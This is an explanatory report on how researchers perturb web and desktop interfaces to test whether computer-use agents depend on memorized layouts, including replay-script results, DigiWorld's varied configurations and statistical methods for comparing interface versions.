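# Changing the interface to test whether web and computer-use agents rely on memorized layouts

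## How agents see a page and why they are trained on frozen copies

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software through its interface, by clicking, typing and scrolling as a person would. A web agent is one that works in a browser. A user states a goal, such as booking a flight or filing a support request, in ordinary language, and the agent works through the pages until it finishes or gives up.

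Developers do much of their training and testing on frozen copies of websites or desktops that reset to the same state before every attempt. This makes experiments repeatable, but it also keeps every button in the same place for thousands of attempts. An agent may therefore succeed because it has learned to recognize a Submit button, or only because it has learned where that particular button is. The agent would get the same score either way until someone redesigned the page, so researchers change the interface, keep the task the same, and check whether the agent still succeeds.

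### From screen to click

An agent works in a loop. It receives the task and an observation of the current screen, then outputs one action. The computer carries out the action, and the agent receives an observation of the resulting screen. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 369 tasks on a real Ubuntu desktop, describes this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. At step t, the computer is in state s_t, and the agent receives observation o_t and chooses action a_t. A transition function maps s_t and a_t to the next state, s_{t+1}. "Partially observable" means that o_t does not capture all of s_t. For example, a screenshot of a shop does not show the contents of a closed menu or the database of orders. The loop ends when the agent declares the task done or impossible, or when it reaches a step limit (15 in the *OSWorld* experiments). The agent's policy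 is the rule that maps the task and the observations so far to the next action.

Observations come in four main formats. A screenshot is the closest to what a person sees. HTML is the page's source code, which the browser organizes into a tree of nested elements. The accessibility tree is the browser's shorter text outline of the page, originally meant for screen readers and other assistive technology. It lists each element's role (such as link or button), its text, and properties such as whether the keyboard can reach it. Operating systems produce similar trees for desktop programs. The fourth format, set-of-marks, is a screenshot with a numbered label on every clickable element.

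The format determines which changes to a page the agent can see. New button colors alter a screenshot but usually leave the accessibility tree untouched. Reordering elements in the code while the styling keeps them in place on the screen changes the tree but not the screenshot. Set-of-marks combines the two, because Xie and colleagues drew their numbered boxes from the accessibility tree, and an element missing from the tree would get no number.

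Web and computer-use agents increasingly work from plain screenshots. According to *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026), a set of training websites from Apple, early web agents were language models that read HTML or accessibility trees. Vision-language models came next, but they located elements poorly and needed set-of-marks to help them. Recent agents use none of these. *Weblica* also uses screenshots alone, partly because the code beneath web pages is so inconsistent that relying on it can hurt an agent on unfamiliar sites. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that spans desktop, mobile and web, makes the screenshot alone its main setting and keeps the accessibility tree for side experiments and debugging.

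An agent must also specify what to click, either by pixel coordinates, as in click(300, 540), or by an element's identifier. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 812 tasks on self-hosted websites, allows both. In one of its examples, the agent clicks an "Add to Cart" button by giving the button's number, 1582. Identifiers let the agent choose from a list, whereas pixel coordinates require grounding, which means finding the screen element that an instruction refers to, usually by giving a point to click. Early agents were weak at grounding. In a sample of 550 failures that Xie and colleagues examined in 2024, more than 75% involved inaccurate clicks.

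An agent's input and output formats can differ. The text-only models in *OSWorld* received no images but had to answer in pixel coordinates, using the position and size that their version of the accessibility tree listed for each element. A text-based agent can therefore rely on coordinates too.

### Why developers freeze websites

Live websites are poor places to test agents because an agent can fail a task there without doing anything wrong. *WebHarbor* (2026), a collection of 153 cloned websites, reports problems with two benchmarks that run on the live web. Bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, and changes to the sites had made 22% of the tasks in WebVoyager obsolete.

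Training on live sites is even worse because an agent early in its training behaves almost at random. Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* warns that such an agent will delete data or buy $5,000 items, and that if a site changes overnight, a recording that was correct yesterday can teach the agent the wrong thing. Site owners also object. In The Star's *Silicon Valley builds Amazon and Gmail copycats to train AI agents* (2025), Div Garg, whose company builds replica sites, described the need to run thousands of agents at once and added, "If you do that on a real website, you will get blocked."

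A frozen copy removes these obstacles and is easy to reset. *OSWorld* runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose complete state can be saved and restored, so a botched attempt does no lasting harm. *WebArena* includes scripts that return its shop, forum, code-hosting site and store-management site to the same initial state. In *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026), a training recipe from Microsoft, the environment restores the working database from a read-only original before every attempt. Local copies are also fast. Kar and colleagues cut the time for one action from about 1.5 seconds to between 50 and 150 milliseconds, and *OSGym* (2025) describes 1,024 copies of an operating system running in parallel and producing about 1,420 recorded attempts a minute.

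Copies also make it possible to score agents automatically, because a program can inspect the files or the database after the agent stops and compare them with the correct result. *REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues) provides deterministic clones of 11 commercial sites, including Amazon, Airbnb, Gmail and United Airlines, with all data, timestamps and interface elements fixed. Its checker compares what the browser has stored before and after the attempt. When a task asks for an answer in words, a second language model judges the answer. Both methods score the result. Epoch AI, a research organization that reviewed *OSWorld*, notes that this benchmark likewise does not penalize a model for reaching the target state by an unexpected route.

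The practice has spread well beyond universities. AI companies pay start-ups for replica sites, and *Google crea un internet aislado y realista* (Europa Press, November 2026) reports that Google built a sealed, realistic internet to test and train its browsing agents. Not every copy is fully sealed, and by Epoch AI's count about 10% of *OSWorld* tasks still depend on live websites. But the interface an agent sees in training tends to stay the same from day to day, down to the pixel.

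### What training rewards

Behavior cloning trains a model to imitate recorded successful attempts by people or a stronger model. Kar and colleagues, for example, recorded a larger model's attempts and kept the 51,700 that a judge model passed as successful. At each step, the training procedure shows the model the task and the observations so far, and adjusts it to make the recorded action a*_t more probable by minimizing the sum of −log π(a*_t | observations, task), where π is the policy. Suppose every recording on a frozen site shows a click on Submit at the point (1100, 650). A model that outputs this point whenever the form appears can reach the same low loss as one that finds the button by its label. This matters even for agents that go on to other kinds of training, since *TimeWarp* (2026), a study of web agents on successive versions of the same sites, describes behavior cloning as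 their common first phase.

Reinforcement learning, the usual next phase, has the model attempt tasks itself instead of learning from recordings. In a widely used variant, group relative policy optimization, the model attempts the same task several times and a checker scores each attempt. Training then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. NVIDIA (2026) trained a vision-language model this way on a test application in which the agent looks up a customer and files a support request. Success on 20 held-out tasks rose from 50% to 85%. In one comparison, the original model entered the right details but saved the request with Normal priority when the task required Urgent, while the trained model set the priority correctly before saving. The trained model does the job better, but it may find the priority menu by its label or may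 have learned where the menu sits. A checker that looks only at the saved request gives both methods the same score, and the held-out tasks don't show which one the model uses because they take place in the same application.

Training on a frozen copy does not discourage agents from memorizing layouts, but it does not necessarily cause them to do so. Large models have already learned a good deal about buttons and labels from earlier training, and positions are hard to memorize on a site with hundreds of different pages. Amazon AGI Lab, however, states without qualification that agents "overfit easily" and lists diverse layouts among the requirements for a good training environment, though it gives no measurement of the effect.

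### A Submit button that moves

In an invented example, a support form fills a screen of 1280 by 720 pixels, with a "Submit" button at the lower right, centered on (1100, 650). The button's identifier in the page's code is "submit-request". Three policies have learned to complete the form, and all three succeed every time on the frozen copy.

One policy clicks the stored point (1100, 650). The purest example is a replay agent, a script that repeats a recorded sequence of actions without looking at the screen. A second policy clicks whatever element has the stored identifier, and a third looks for the button by its label.

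Designers change the form in one of three ways. They move the button to the top of the page and put "Cancel" in its old place, leave the button where it was and relabel it "Send request", or translate the page into German, so that the button reads "Absenden".

| Policy | Button moves | New label | German page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored coordinate | Fails: clicks "Cancel" | Succeeds | Succeeds if the longer German text does not shift the layout |
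| Stored identifier | Succeeds if the identifier stays the same | Succeeds | Succeeds if the identifier stays the same |
| Label | Succeeds | Depends on how it matches the label | Depends on how it matches the label |

The label policy fails the relabeling and translation tests if it searches for the exact word "Submit". If it responds to what the label means, it passes all three tests, as a person who reads German would. The stored-coordinate policy is the crudest, but it passes the relabeling test. A researcher who tested only new labels would rank it above the exact-word search and might conclude that it understood the form.

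An agent that relies on a stored identifier can pass every test in the table without understanding what the button does, and then fail when programmers rebuild the page and rename its elements. An identifier that programmers wrote into the page may last through several redesigns. But *WebArena*'s numbers come from software that goes through the page's tree and numbers the elements in it, so a stored number may point to a different element, or to none, after a modest change to the page.

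### The question a changed interface can answer

Moving, relabeling and translating the button are all interface perturbations, which are deliberate changes to the look or arrangement of an interface that leave the task and its correct outcome unchanged. Adding a required field to the form would not qualify, because the correct outcome would then include new information. Because a perturbation doesn't change the correct final state, the same checker can score the original and the altered page. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025), a set of six configurable apps from Meta, gives a score of 1 if the app's state equals the target state and 0 otherwise, regardless of the app's fonts or colors.

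*OpenApps* also describes the limitation of frozen copies formally. A conventional benchmark measures success on one version of an app, A₁, with one choice of font, color and content. Users will meet a mixture of versions A₁, A₂, …, and a score on A₁ alone cannot show how much success varies across the others. *OpenApps* varies both content and appearance, and some of its variations, such as deliberately misleading descriptions, make an app harder to use rather than just different.

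An agent that does well on a frozen copy may depend on the position, identifier, exact wording or meaning of interface elements, or on several of these at once. To judge whether it would also do well on a changed site, we need to know which of these features it depends on and whether they would stay the same there.

An agent can fail on the changed page without having memorized the old layout. If it clicks the empty spot where Submit used to be, a memorized position is the natural explanation. But if the redesign has pushed the button below the visible part of the page and the agent never scrolls down, the change may have made the page harder to use, for people too. The agent may also have failed by chance. Xie and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves some randomness in each choice of action, so the same agent can pass and then fail on an unchanged page.

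## How far a script that never looks at the screen can get

Building a replay agent for a whole benchmark takes only one recorded success per task. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, built one at Meta and ran it on three benchmarks. On two of them, this roughly one-megabyte script scored at least as high as the model whose actions it repeated.

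### Recording a model and playing it back

The recordings came from the best-performing frontier model on each benchmark. That was Claude Opus 4.6 for OSWorld, the Ubuntu desktop benchmark, and for DigiWorld, a set of phone apps that the Meta team built. For MobileWorld, a set of 201 phone tasks, it was Gemini 3 Pro. The script cannot react to a pop-up or a slow page.

D'Oro and colleagues used only 96 of MobileWorld's 201 tasks. They left out 40 that need outside cloud services they had no credentials for, 57 that rely on two chat and social-media servers that kept failing on their machines, and 8 shopping tasks that failed in every run of every model, apparently because of a fault in the app. Some of the remaining 96 still use the live internet.

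| Benchmark | Starting state | Source model | Source model's success | Script's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Fixed | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (96 tasks) | Fixed | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | Varied | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

The script's half-point lead on OSWorld amounts to about two tasks out of 369, and its lead on MobileWorld to eight or nine out of 96. D'Oro and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores, so their word "outperforms" is too strong for OSWorld. It is still striking that a program with no access to the screen scored about the same as a frontier model there.

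### Why replay turns luck into a score

The source model may fail a task on one run and succeed on another, but the script needs only one successful run to copy. Its expected score is therefore the source model's pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over all tasks.

The proof assumes that every attempt at a task starts from the same state, that the same actions from that state always lead to the same result, and that the k recording attempts are independent. Let p_i be the source model's chance of solving task i on a single attempt.

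1. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p_i.
2. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p_i)^k, because they are independent.
3. At least one attempt succeeds, and leaves a recording to store, with probability 1 − (1 − p_i)^k.
4. If a recording exists, replaying it is certain to succeed, because the starting state and the actions are the same as before. If none exists, the script has nothing to play and fails. The script's chance of passing task i is therefore also 1 − (1 − p_i)^k.
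5. Averaging over the N tasks gives the script's expected success rate, (1/N) Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k], which is the definition of pass@k.

If a model solves a task 30% of the time and we record five attempts, the chance that all five fail is 0.7^5, or about 17%. The script therefore passes about 83% of the time, compared with 30% for the model itself. With ten recordings, it passes about 97% of the time.

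The gain comes entirely from tasks that the model solves only some of the time. Suppose a benchmark has three tasks, with success chances of 1, 0.3 and 0. The model averages 43.3%. With k = 5, the script averages (1 + 0.832 + 0)/3, or 61.1%. The formula has to be applied to each task before averaging. Applying it to the 43.3% average instead would give 94%, which is far too high.

The script is at least as likely as the model to succeed on any task. If the model fails a task with probability q, all k recorded attempts fail with probability q^k, which is never more than q and is smaller whenever q is between 0 and 1 and k is at least 2. D'Oro and colleagues add that if the model has any chance at all on every task, enough recordings bring the script's expected score as close to 100% as one likes. For a task that the model solves once in a hundred attempts, the script needs about 300 recordings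 to reach a 95% chance of success. If nobody can solve a task, the script's chance stays at zero however many attempts are recorded. Real benchmarks contain such tasks. In an audit of failed attempts, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found an OSWorld task that asks about the battery level on a virtual machine with no battery.

According to the theorem, the script's expected score would equal the model's with one recording attempt per task (k = 1). The near-tie on OSWorld in the table could come from a small k or from a model that solves mostly the same tasks every time. D'Oro and colleagues do not state k, so their scores are consistent with the theorem but do not test it.

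They also conclude that pass@k, which some researchers report as a measure of an agent's ability, is poorly suited to agents that operate software. It comes from code generation, where a tester can run k candidate programs in isolation and keep one that works. An agent that operates software changes it as it goes, so if four attempts at a bank transfer pay the wrong person, a correct fifth attempt does not recover the money.

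### When a recording does not repeat

Real software is only approximately deterministic. *AndroidFlux* (2026), which tests how phone agents recover from their own mistakes, tried to return phones to 80 recorded error states by replaying the actions that had led to them. This worked for 65 of them. In the other 15, the same actions led to a different state, mainly because of changes left by earlier tasks. For example, some screens list apps by most recent use, so an app's position depends on which tasks ran before.

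Replayed actions can fail on desktops too. *TreeCUA* (2026), a method for collecting training data, returns a desktop to an earlier state by resetting it and replaying the actions, then compares the new screenshot with the old one pixel by pixel. It ignores small differences such as a blinking cursor, but discards the run if a pop-up or a failed page load has changed the screen. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) points out that the order of tasks also matters on WebArena, because its copy of Reddit limits how often a user may post. Posting tasks run one after another are therefore much more likely to fail.

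A replay can also reach its last step without completing the task. *PreAct* (Li, 2026) used a language model to turn successful runs into reusable programs, then tested them after a reset. One program opened the contacts app, went through the whole form and pressed Save, but no contact appeared because a stale field had left the name blank. This is limited evidence against plain replay, because translating a run into a program can introduce errors that a literal recording would not have.

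The proof can account for such failures. If a stored recording works again only with probability r, the script's chance of solving a task becomes r[1 − (1 − p)^k]. With p = 0.3, k = 5 and r = 0.85, that is still 71%, more than twice the model's own rate of 30%. But on a task that the model always solves, the script now does worse than the model.

A replayed script is more likely to fail on longer tasks. Tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) take agents more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the original OSWorld. If each step had a one-in-a-thousand chance of going differently on replay, a 30-step recording would work 97% of the time and a 250-step recording 78%. Length alone would therefore lower the script's score but not stop replay from working.

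### DigiWorld: the same task in thousands of settings

D'Oro and colleagues designed DigiWorld so that a replayed recording would rarely start from the same state twice. It has 15 custom-built Android apps for uses such as email, messaging, banking, shopping, music, travel and smart-home control. Each app keeps its data in a local database. The benchmark has 387 task templates, called scenarios, such as "Send $<amount> to <recipient>". Filling in the blanks produces more than 4,300 task instances.

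Four things can vary independently:

- the task's parameters, such as sending $50 or $200
- the data profile, meaning everything in the app's database, such as 3 contacts or 50
- the theme, which sets colors, fonts and how densely the app packs its layout
- the starting state, such as the home screen or the settings page

With about ten data profiles, ten themes and ten starting states per app, this produces over 3.2 million configurations, or more than 8,000 per scenario.

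Random combination on this scale would produce many broken tasks, such as a transfer from an empty account, so three automatic checks run before any agent attempts the tasks. A coherence check fills in references from the loaded database, so a task about a room in the smart-home app names one that exists there. A feasibility check tests each combination of task and data profile against explicit conditions, such as that the wallet holds at least the amount to transfer, or that an account that can store only a few addresses has space for another. A triviality check runs the scoring program on the starting state and throws out any configuration in which the task is already complete. After an attempt, database queries compare the final state with the initial one, and for questions they compare the agent's answer with the correct value in the database.

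These checks establish that the required data exist and that the task has not already been done, which makes it less likely that the script scored only 6.9% because many tasks were impossible. They do not show that every configuration is equally easy. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 45.7% of the attempts, so an agent that looks at the screen can do a large share of the tasks.

Even if someone stored a successful attempt for every configuration, a script that never looks at the screen could not detect which configuration it was in, so it could not choose the right recording.

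### What broke the script

The tasks that the script still completes on DigiWorld are simple navigation tasks, such as opening the contacts list or logging out. The buttons for these tasks stay in the same place whatever the data, theme or starting state, so the stored taps still land on them. The script almost always fails at tasks that depend on the data, such as searching or filtering.

The fall from 71.1% on OSWorld to 6.9% on DigiWorld does not isolate the effect of layout, because DigiWorld changes much more than layout. In the replay test, each attempt used a new combination of data, theme and starting state. If a recording begins on the home screen and the app now opens on the settings page, the first tap misses its target, even if no button on either page has moved. New data can also make a script fail. Of the 387 scenarios, 150 require the agent to report a piece of information,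 such as an account balance. A script that repeats the old balance gives a wrong answer even when it visits the right screens.

Changing the data can also shift the layout. In a list of 50 contacts, the person to pay may appear much lower than in a list of three. The script can then fail because a position changed, even though nobody redesigned the interface. D'Oro and colleagues report the script's score only with all the factors varied together, so we can't tell how much of the collapse each one caused. They do separate the factors for the models, and find that none of the four dominates. Running the script with only the theme changed, and the data and starting state held fixed, would begin to separate the factors for the script too.

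In *Reuse, Rewrite, or Reject*, Bai, Zhang and Feng (2026) reuse recorded steps to make phone agents faster. They sort the reasons a recording may no longer work into six groups, only one of which concerns layout. Three are in the app: a changed background state, a changed layout or workflow, and an interruption such as a dialog box. The other three are in the request: a different value, a different person or product, and different wording.

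*EchoPath* (Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of what a script loses when positions shift and little else changes. It recorded successful OSWorld runs at 1920 by 1080 pixels and replayed them at 1600 by 900, changing only the resolution. Unlike a script that never looks at the screen, the replay searches the current screenshot for a small stored image of each target and corrects the click. It can also call on a model when the search fails. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as that model, it completed 145 of 159 tasks. The recorded order of steps still worked, and the recording mostly lacked a way to locate the targets. On DigiWorld, locating targets would help when a button has moved but would not supply a new account balance.

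### Whether the models memorize too

D'Oro and colleagues' experiment shows that an agent could pass fixed benchmarks from memory. They draw a broader conclusion, that these benchmarks largely measure whether an agent has the correct action sequence rather than whether it can reason about what it sees. But the script succeeds because it was given a recording from the same task it is tested on. The model that made the recording had no such help during the run and may have completed the task by reading the screen.

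Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost 39 points above the script on DigiWorld. A fixed sequence of clicks cannot explain that difference, which suggests that the agent often uses what is on the screen. Its drop from 70.6% on OSWorld to 45.7% on DigiWorld is not a measure of memorization, because the two benchmarks differ in device, apps and tasks.

Memorization remains possible on the fixed benchmarks. Dong and colleagues note that public task instructions and reference solutions can enter a model's training data, and that developers can tune an agent to a particular benchmark. Either would raise an agent's score without making it better at using software. The replay experiment cannot detect this because it does not test what the models learned.

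*Agent-ScanKit* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested the models themselves for memorization. It took screens on which an agent had clicked correctly, blacked out the target, and asked the agent to click again. Across 11 open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from 45% to over 99% of the new clicks landed within 50 pixels of the earlier one, depending on the model. The range was similar when the target was painted over with colors from the surrounding pixels, which leaves no black box to attract a click.

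This is better evidence of reliance on position than the replay result, but the rest of the page stayed where it was, so an agent may work out from the neighboring items where the missing one belongs. A person asked to click a blacked-out "Save" beside a visible "Cancel" might well choose the same spot. The models are also much smaller than the frontier models that D'Oro and colleagues recorded.

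### Rules written for one site

Developers can put knowledge of a site into an agent by hand, with no recording or training. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues warned that a lookup table could in principle score 100% on many agent benchmarks, and they found a milder version of the problem in SteP, the agent at the top of WebArena's leaderboard. SteP scored 35.8%, more than 10 points ahead of the next agent. *SteP* (2023), the paper that introduced it, reports 33% over 804 of the 812 tasks. Its largest gain by far was on the Reddit copy, where success rose from 11% to 59%.

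SteP gives a language model separate instructions for different kinds of subtask. Kapoor and colleagues found that its developers had written some of these for the specific tasks in WebArena. To open a user's profile on the Reddit copy, for instance, the agent adds "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that this made sense for the developers, who wanted reusable procedures for tasks known in advance, but they object that a company choosing an agent from the leaderboard would take the score as a prediction of how well the agent works on other websites.

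Kapoor and colleagues did not run SteP on an altered site, so we can only predict that it would do worse on one. The profile rule would stop working if the site changed the structure of its URLs, but it would still work if a redesign moved every button on the page, because it never uses the buttons.

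## How an interface change is made and its effect measured

To expose a shortcut such as a stored click or a rule written for one site, researchers have to change the feature the shortcut depends on. They also need to separate the effect of that change from variation in the agent's behavior that would occur without it.

### Four ways to change an interface

One method starts from a saved copy of a real page. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) uses pages from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded web tasks that stores each page as a single archive file. A program opens the file in a browser and injects style rules and scripts that recolor, shrink or reorder the page's elements. This works on any archived site. But an archived page has no working server, so researchers can test whether a model clicks the right element but not whether an agent completes a task.

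Apps built for testing can offer the same kind of control and remain functional. *OpenApps*, by Ullrich and colleagues, stores each app's colors, fonts, titles and data in plain text files, and editing a file produces a new version of the app. The ready-made settings include a dark theme, a black-and-white theme, a hard-to-read script font, longer descriptions, misleading text and German text. These settings don't change the order of the steps in a task, and doing so would require rewriting the app's code.

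*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) changed the OSWorld desktop's settings for wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, icon theme and time zone. The paper describes all of these changes as purely cosmetic, but the time zone is a doubtful case because it changes the times that an agent reads on the screen.

A deeper change replaces the whole front end, the part of a site that runs in the browser, and keeps the database. *TimeWarp* has six front ends for each of its three sites: an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop. The goals stay the same, but the steps to reach them can differ. In one version of the news site, the agent has to click an icon before it can type a search. The shop's pages average 4.4 clickable elements in the sparsest version and 34.7 in the busiest.

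However, each version changes many things at once, including some that affect how hard the tasks are. The oldest encyclopedia, for example, puts its search box at the bottom of the page and offers no suggestions as the agent types. Building six versions also takes about six times as much work as building one, and the older designs are inexact reconstructions from archived snapshots.

Researchers can avoid reconstructing an interface by installing another release of real software. *SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) used GitLab, a site for managing code. Its agents built up reusable notes and procedures on version 15.7 and then worked on versions 16.11 and 18.9. These changes are realistic because real users went through the same upgrades, but the researchers could not choose what changed or separate one change from another.

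El Hattami and colleagues partly addressed this problem by running the agent twice on each new version, once with "frozen" knowledge from version 15.7 and once with "fresh" knowledge gathered on the new version. If the new GitLab is simply harder to use, both runs should do worse. A gap between them suggests that the frozen knowledge is out of date.

### From an archived page to a test case

Wang and colleagues call their program for altering archived pages GUI-DR. The "DR" stands for domain randomization, a technique from robotics that varies the look of a simulator at random so that a robot learns what stays constant. The program takes an archived page, a recorded action such as a click, a description of the target element and the name of the change to make. It then does the following:

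1. **Render.** Open the archived page in a browser.
2. **Perturb.** Apply one of four variants. "Original" changes nothing. "Style" injects a randomly chosen visual style and shuffles elements on the page. "Precision" scales the page to 70%. "Text shrink" reduces each font size f to 0.8f, but never sets it below 11.
3. **Relocate the target.** Find the same element on the altered page and record its new bounding box, the rectangle around it.
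4. **Regenerate the instruction.** Write a direct instruction, such as "Click on 'Submit' button". Then find the nearest interactive element and write a relational instruction, such as "Click on the button above 'Email'".
5. **Capture.** Take a screenshot and store it with the new bounding box and both instructions.

A click counts as a hit if it lands inside the button's new box. If scoring still used the old box, a model that found the moved button would fail, and one that clicked the old spot would pass.

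Some details of the procedure limit what the results can show. The "style" change alters both the order and the look of elements, so a failure on a restyled page may come from either. "Text shrink" is mild, since it reduces a font size of 16 to 12.8 but a size of 12 only to 11. Relational instructions, unlike direct ones, can also change with the page, because the program looks for the neighboring element after altering the page. If shuffling gives the target a new neighbor, the two test cases differ in their instructions as well as their interfaces.

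Scaling a page changes how hard its buttons are to click as well as where they are. Suppose a page shrinks toward its upper left corner to 70% of its width and height. A button centered on (1000, 500) moves to (700, 350), so a click on the old point misses. But the button also shrinks to 49% of its original area, so a model with slightly inaccurate aim would miss it more often even if the model had never seen the page before. A button near the upper left corner hardly moves, so a memorized click may still hit it.

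Automatic changes can also break a page, so people reviewed every test case. They kept a case only if all four variants met five conditions:

- The bounding box belongs to the right element.
- The box is centered on that element.
- The element's text and surroundings are realistic.
- The page as a whole is not extremely unrealistic, though slight overlap between elements is acceptable.
- The instruction fits exactly one element.

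This left 390 cases, each in four variants. The review makes it unlikely that a model failed because the task had become impossible, but a partly covered button can pass the review and still be harder to recognize. Wang and colleagues filtered a separate set of training examples with a stronger model instead of people. That would be a poor way to choose test cases, because it would tend to remove the pages where a change confuses a capable model.

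When an agent has to complete a whole task, researchers can check that the task is solvable by having people attempt it. In *TimeWarp*, people succeeded on 97.1% of the tasks in each of the six versions. The tasks are therefore possible in every version, but the success rate does not measure how long each version took people.

### Comparing two versions

The simplest design tests the agent on the same n cases with the original interface and with a changed one. The agent succeeds only on the original in b cases and only on the changed version in c cases. In the remaining cases, the outcome is the same on both.

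The net drop is the success rate on the original minus the success rate on the changed version. Cases with the same outcome cancel out, which leaves

net drop = 100 × (b − c) / n, in percentage points.

The flip rate counts changes in either direction:

flip rate = (b + c) / n.

If 20 out of 100 cases get worse and 18 get better, the net drop is 2 points but the flip rate is 38%. The net drop measures how the agent's average performance changes after a redesign, but someone who relies on the agent for one particular task should also care about the flip rate.

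McNemar's test asks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain. If the change has no overall effect, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Among b + c tosses, the difference b − c then averages zero and has a variance of b + c. The test statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

The 1 is a small correction for approximating whole-number counts with a smooth curve. When the change has no overall effect, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. The approximation is poor when there are few flips, so Wang and colleagues calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly when b + c is below 25.

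They ran this test separately in 12 configurations: three models, each with direct and relational instructions, and each with and without written reasoning before the click. They also add up the flips across all 12, which gives 12 × 390 = 4,680 comparisons for each kind of change. Applying McNemar's test to these totals is this report's own calculation:

| | Zoom to 70% | Restyling |
|---|---|---|
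| Worse (b) | 485 | 378 |
| Better (c) | 241 | 320 |
| Flip rate | 15.5% | 14.9% |
| Net drop | 5.2 points | 1.2 points |
| McNemar's χ² | 243² / 726 = 81.3 | 57² / 698 = 4.7 |
| Probability of so large a value by chance | Less than one in a billion | About 3% |

Restyling and zooming reverse almost the same share of outcomes, but zooming makes outcomes worse about twice as often as it makes them better. On these totals, even the small effect of restyling is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

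### Why pooled counts look too certain

The result for restyling depends on treating 4,680 comparisons as independent, but they are not, because they come from only 390 cases, each used 12 times. If a new style covers part of a button, all three models may miss it, with either kind of instruction. That one page can then add as many as 12 flips to the "worse" column. The three models also share a base model, so they are likely to have weaknesses in common.

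The standard correction divides the test statistic by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of results per case and ρ is the correlation between the changes in those results. With m = 12, a correlation of 0.02 is enough to bring the restyling statistic below 3.84. The separate tests also give little evidence of an effect, since only one of the 12 was significant for restyling. Even if restyling had no effect, 12 tests at the 5% level would produce 0.6 false positives on average.

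At the extreme, where all 12 results for a case always change together, the divisor is 12. The statistic would then still be 6.8 for zooming but would fall to 0.4 for restyling. The overall harm from zooming is therefore hard to attribute to chance, unless cases from the same website also closely resemble one another.

D'Oro and colleagues demonstrated the general problem in a simulation based on their DigiWorld results. They calculated 95% confidence intervals with the bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times and measures how much the score varies. A 95% interval should contain the true score 95% of the time. The intervals did so 17% of the time when they redrew only the individual attempts, 56% when they also redrew the interface configurations, and 95% when they redrew the tasks as well. For GUI-Perturbed, the equivalent would be to redraw whole cases and keep each case's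 12 results together.

### Comparing many versions

With more than two versions, there is no single net drop. *TimeWarp* reports the version spread, which is the gap between an agent's best and worst success rates:

version spread = max p_v − min p_v,

where p_v is the success rate on version v. It is easy to understand, but it uses only the two most extreme results and ignores the rest.

To compare DigiWorld's four kinds of variation, which they call axes, D'Oro and colleagues form pairs of configurations that differ only along one axis, such as a light and a dark theme. The mean absolute deviation for the axis is

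MAD = (1/|P|) × Σ |p₁ − p₂|,

where P is the set of pairs, and p₁ and p₂ are the success rates of the two configurations in a pair. Taking absolute values stops improvements from canceling out losses. It also stops random errors from canceling out. For a task that an agent solves half the time, two sets of 20 attempts differ by about 0.13 on average even when the configurations are identical. The MADs for DigiWorld range from 0.09 to 0.21, so some of what they measure may be noise.

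A further approach compares the variation within one version with the variation across all of them. For each task, Ullrich and colleagues calculate two standard deviations of the agent's 0-or-1 scores, one from repeated attempts on a single version and one from attempts on all versions together. They then take the ratio:

ratio = deviation within one version / deviation across all versions.

Suppose an agent passes a task 90% of the time on half the versions and 10% of the time on the other half. Within each version, the standard deviation of the pass/fail result is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. Across all versions, the agent passes half the time, so the standard deviation is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. The ratio of the within-version figure to the overall figure is 0.6.

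If the versions made no difference, the ratio should be 1. But Ullrich and colleagues used three random seeds per task, and small samples tend to understate the variation within a version. An agent that passes a task half the time will get the same result on all three attempts in one case out of four, which makes the measured deviation zero. The ratio can therefore fall below 1 even when the versions make no difference.

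### How noise imitates sensitivity

The version spread, the gap between an agent's highest and lowest success rates across versions, has a similar flaw. Even if six versions are equally difficult for an agent, its measured success rates will differ by chance. For six independent estimates with roughly normal errors, the gap averages about 2.5 standard errors and exceeds 4.0 one time in 20. The average gap is 1.1 standard errors for two versions and 3.1 for ten, so adding versions tends to widen the spread even when they are all equally difficult.

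*TimeWarp* has enough detail for a rough check of how much this matters. It has 231 goals. The training set contains 768 combinations of goal and version, or 128 goals on six versions, which leaves 103 goals for testing. With three runs of each, every success rate rests on 309 attempts. The standard error is then √(p(1 − p)/309), where p is the agent's average success rate. The following table is this report's own calculation for two untrained models, meaning models without any training on these sites:

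| | Qwen-3 4B, reading the accessibility tree | Qwen-3 VL 8B, using set-of-marks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 20.4% | About 12% |
| Standard error for one version | 2.3 points | 1.8 points |
| Average spread from chance alone | 5.8 points | 4.7 points |
| Spread that chance exceeds one time in 20 | 9.2 points | 7.4 points |
| Observed spread | 4.5 points | 18.8 points |

The spread of about 5 points is no larger than we would expect if the six versions were equally difficult, but the spread of about 19 points is ten standard errors wide, too large for chance to be a credible explanation.

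The calculation probably overstates the noise somewhat, because an agent may solve some goals every time and others never, and such goals add no variation between runs. If this halved the variance, the average spread due to chance would fall from 5.8 to 4.1 points, and a spread of 5 points would still be unremarkable.

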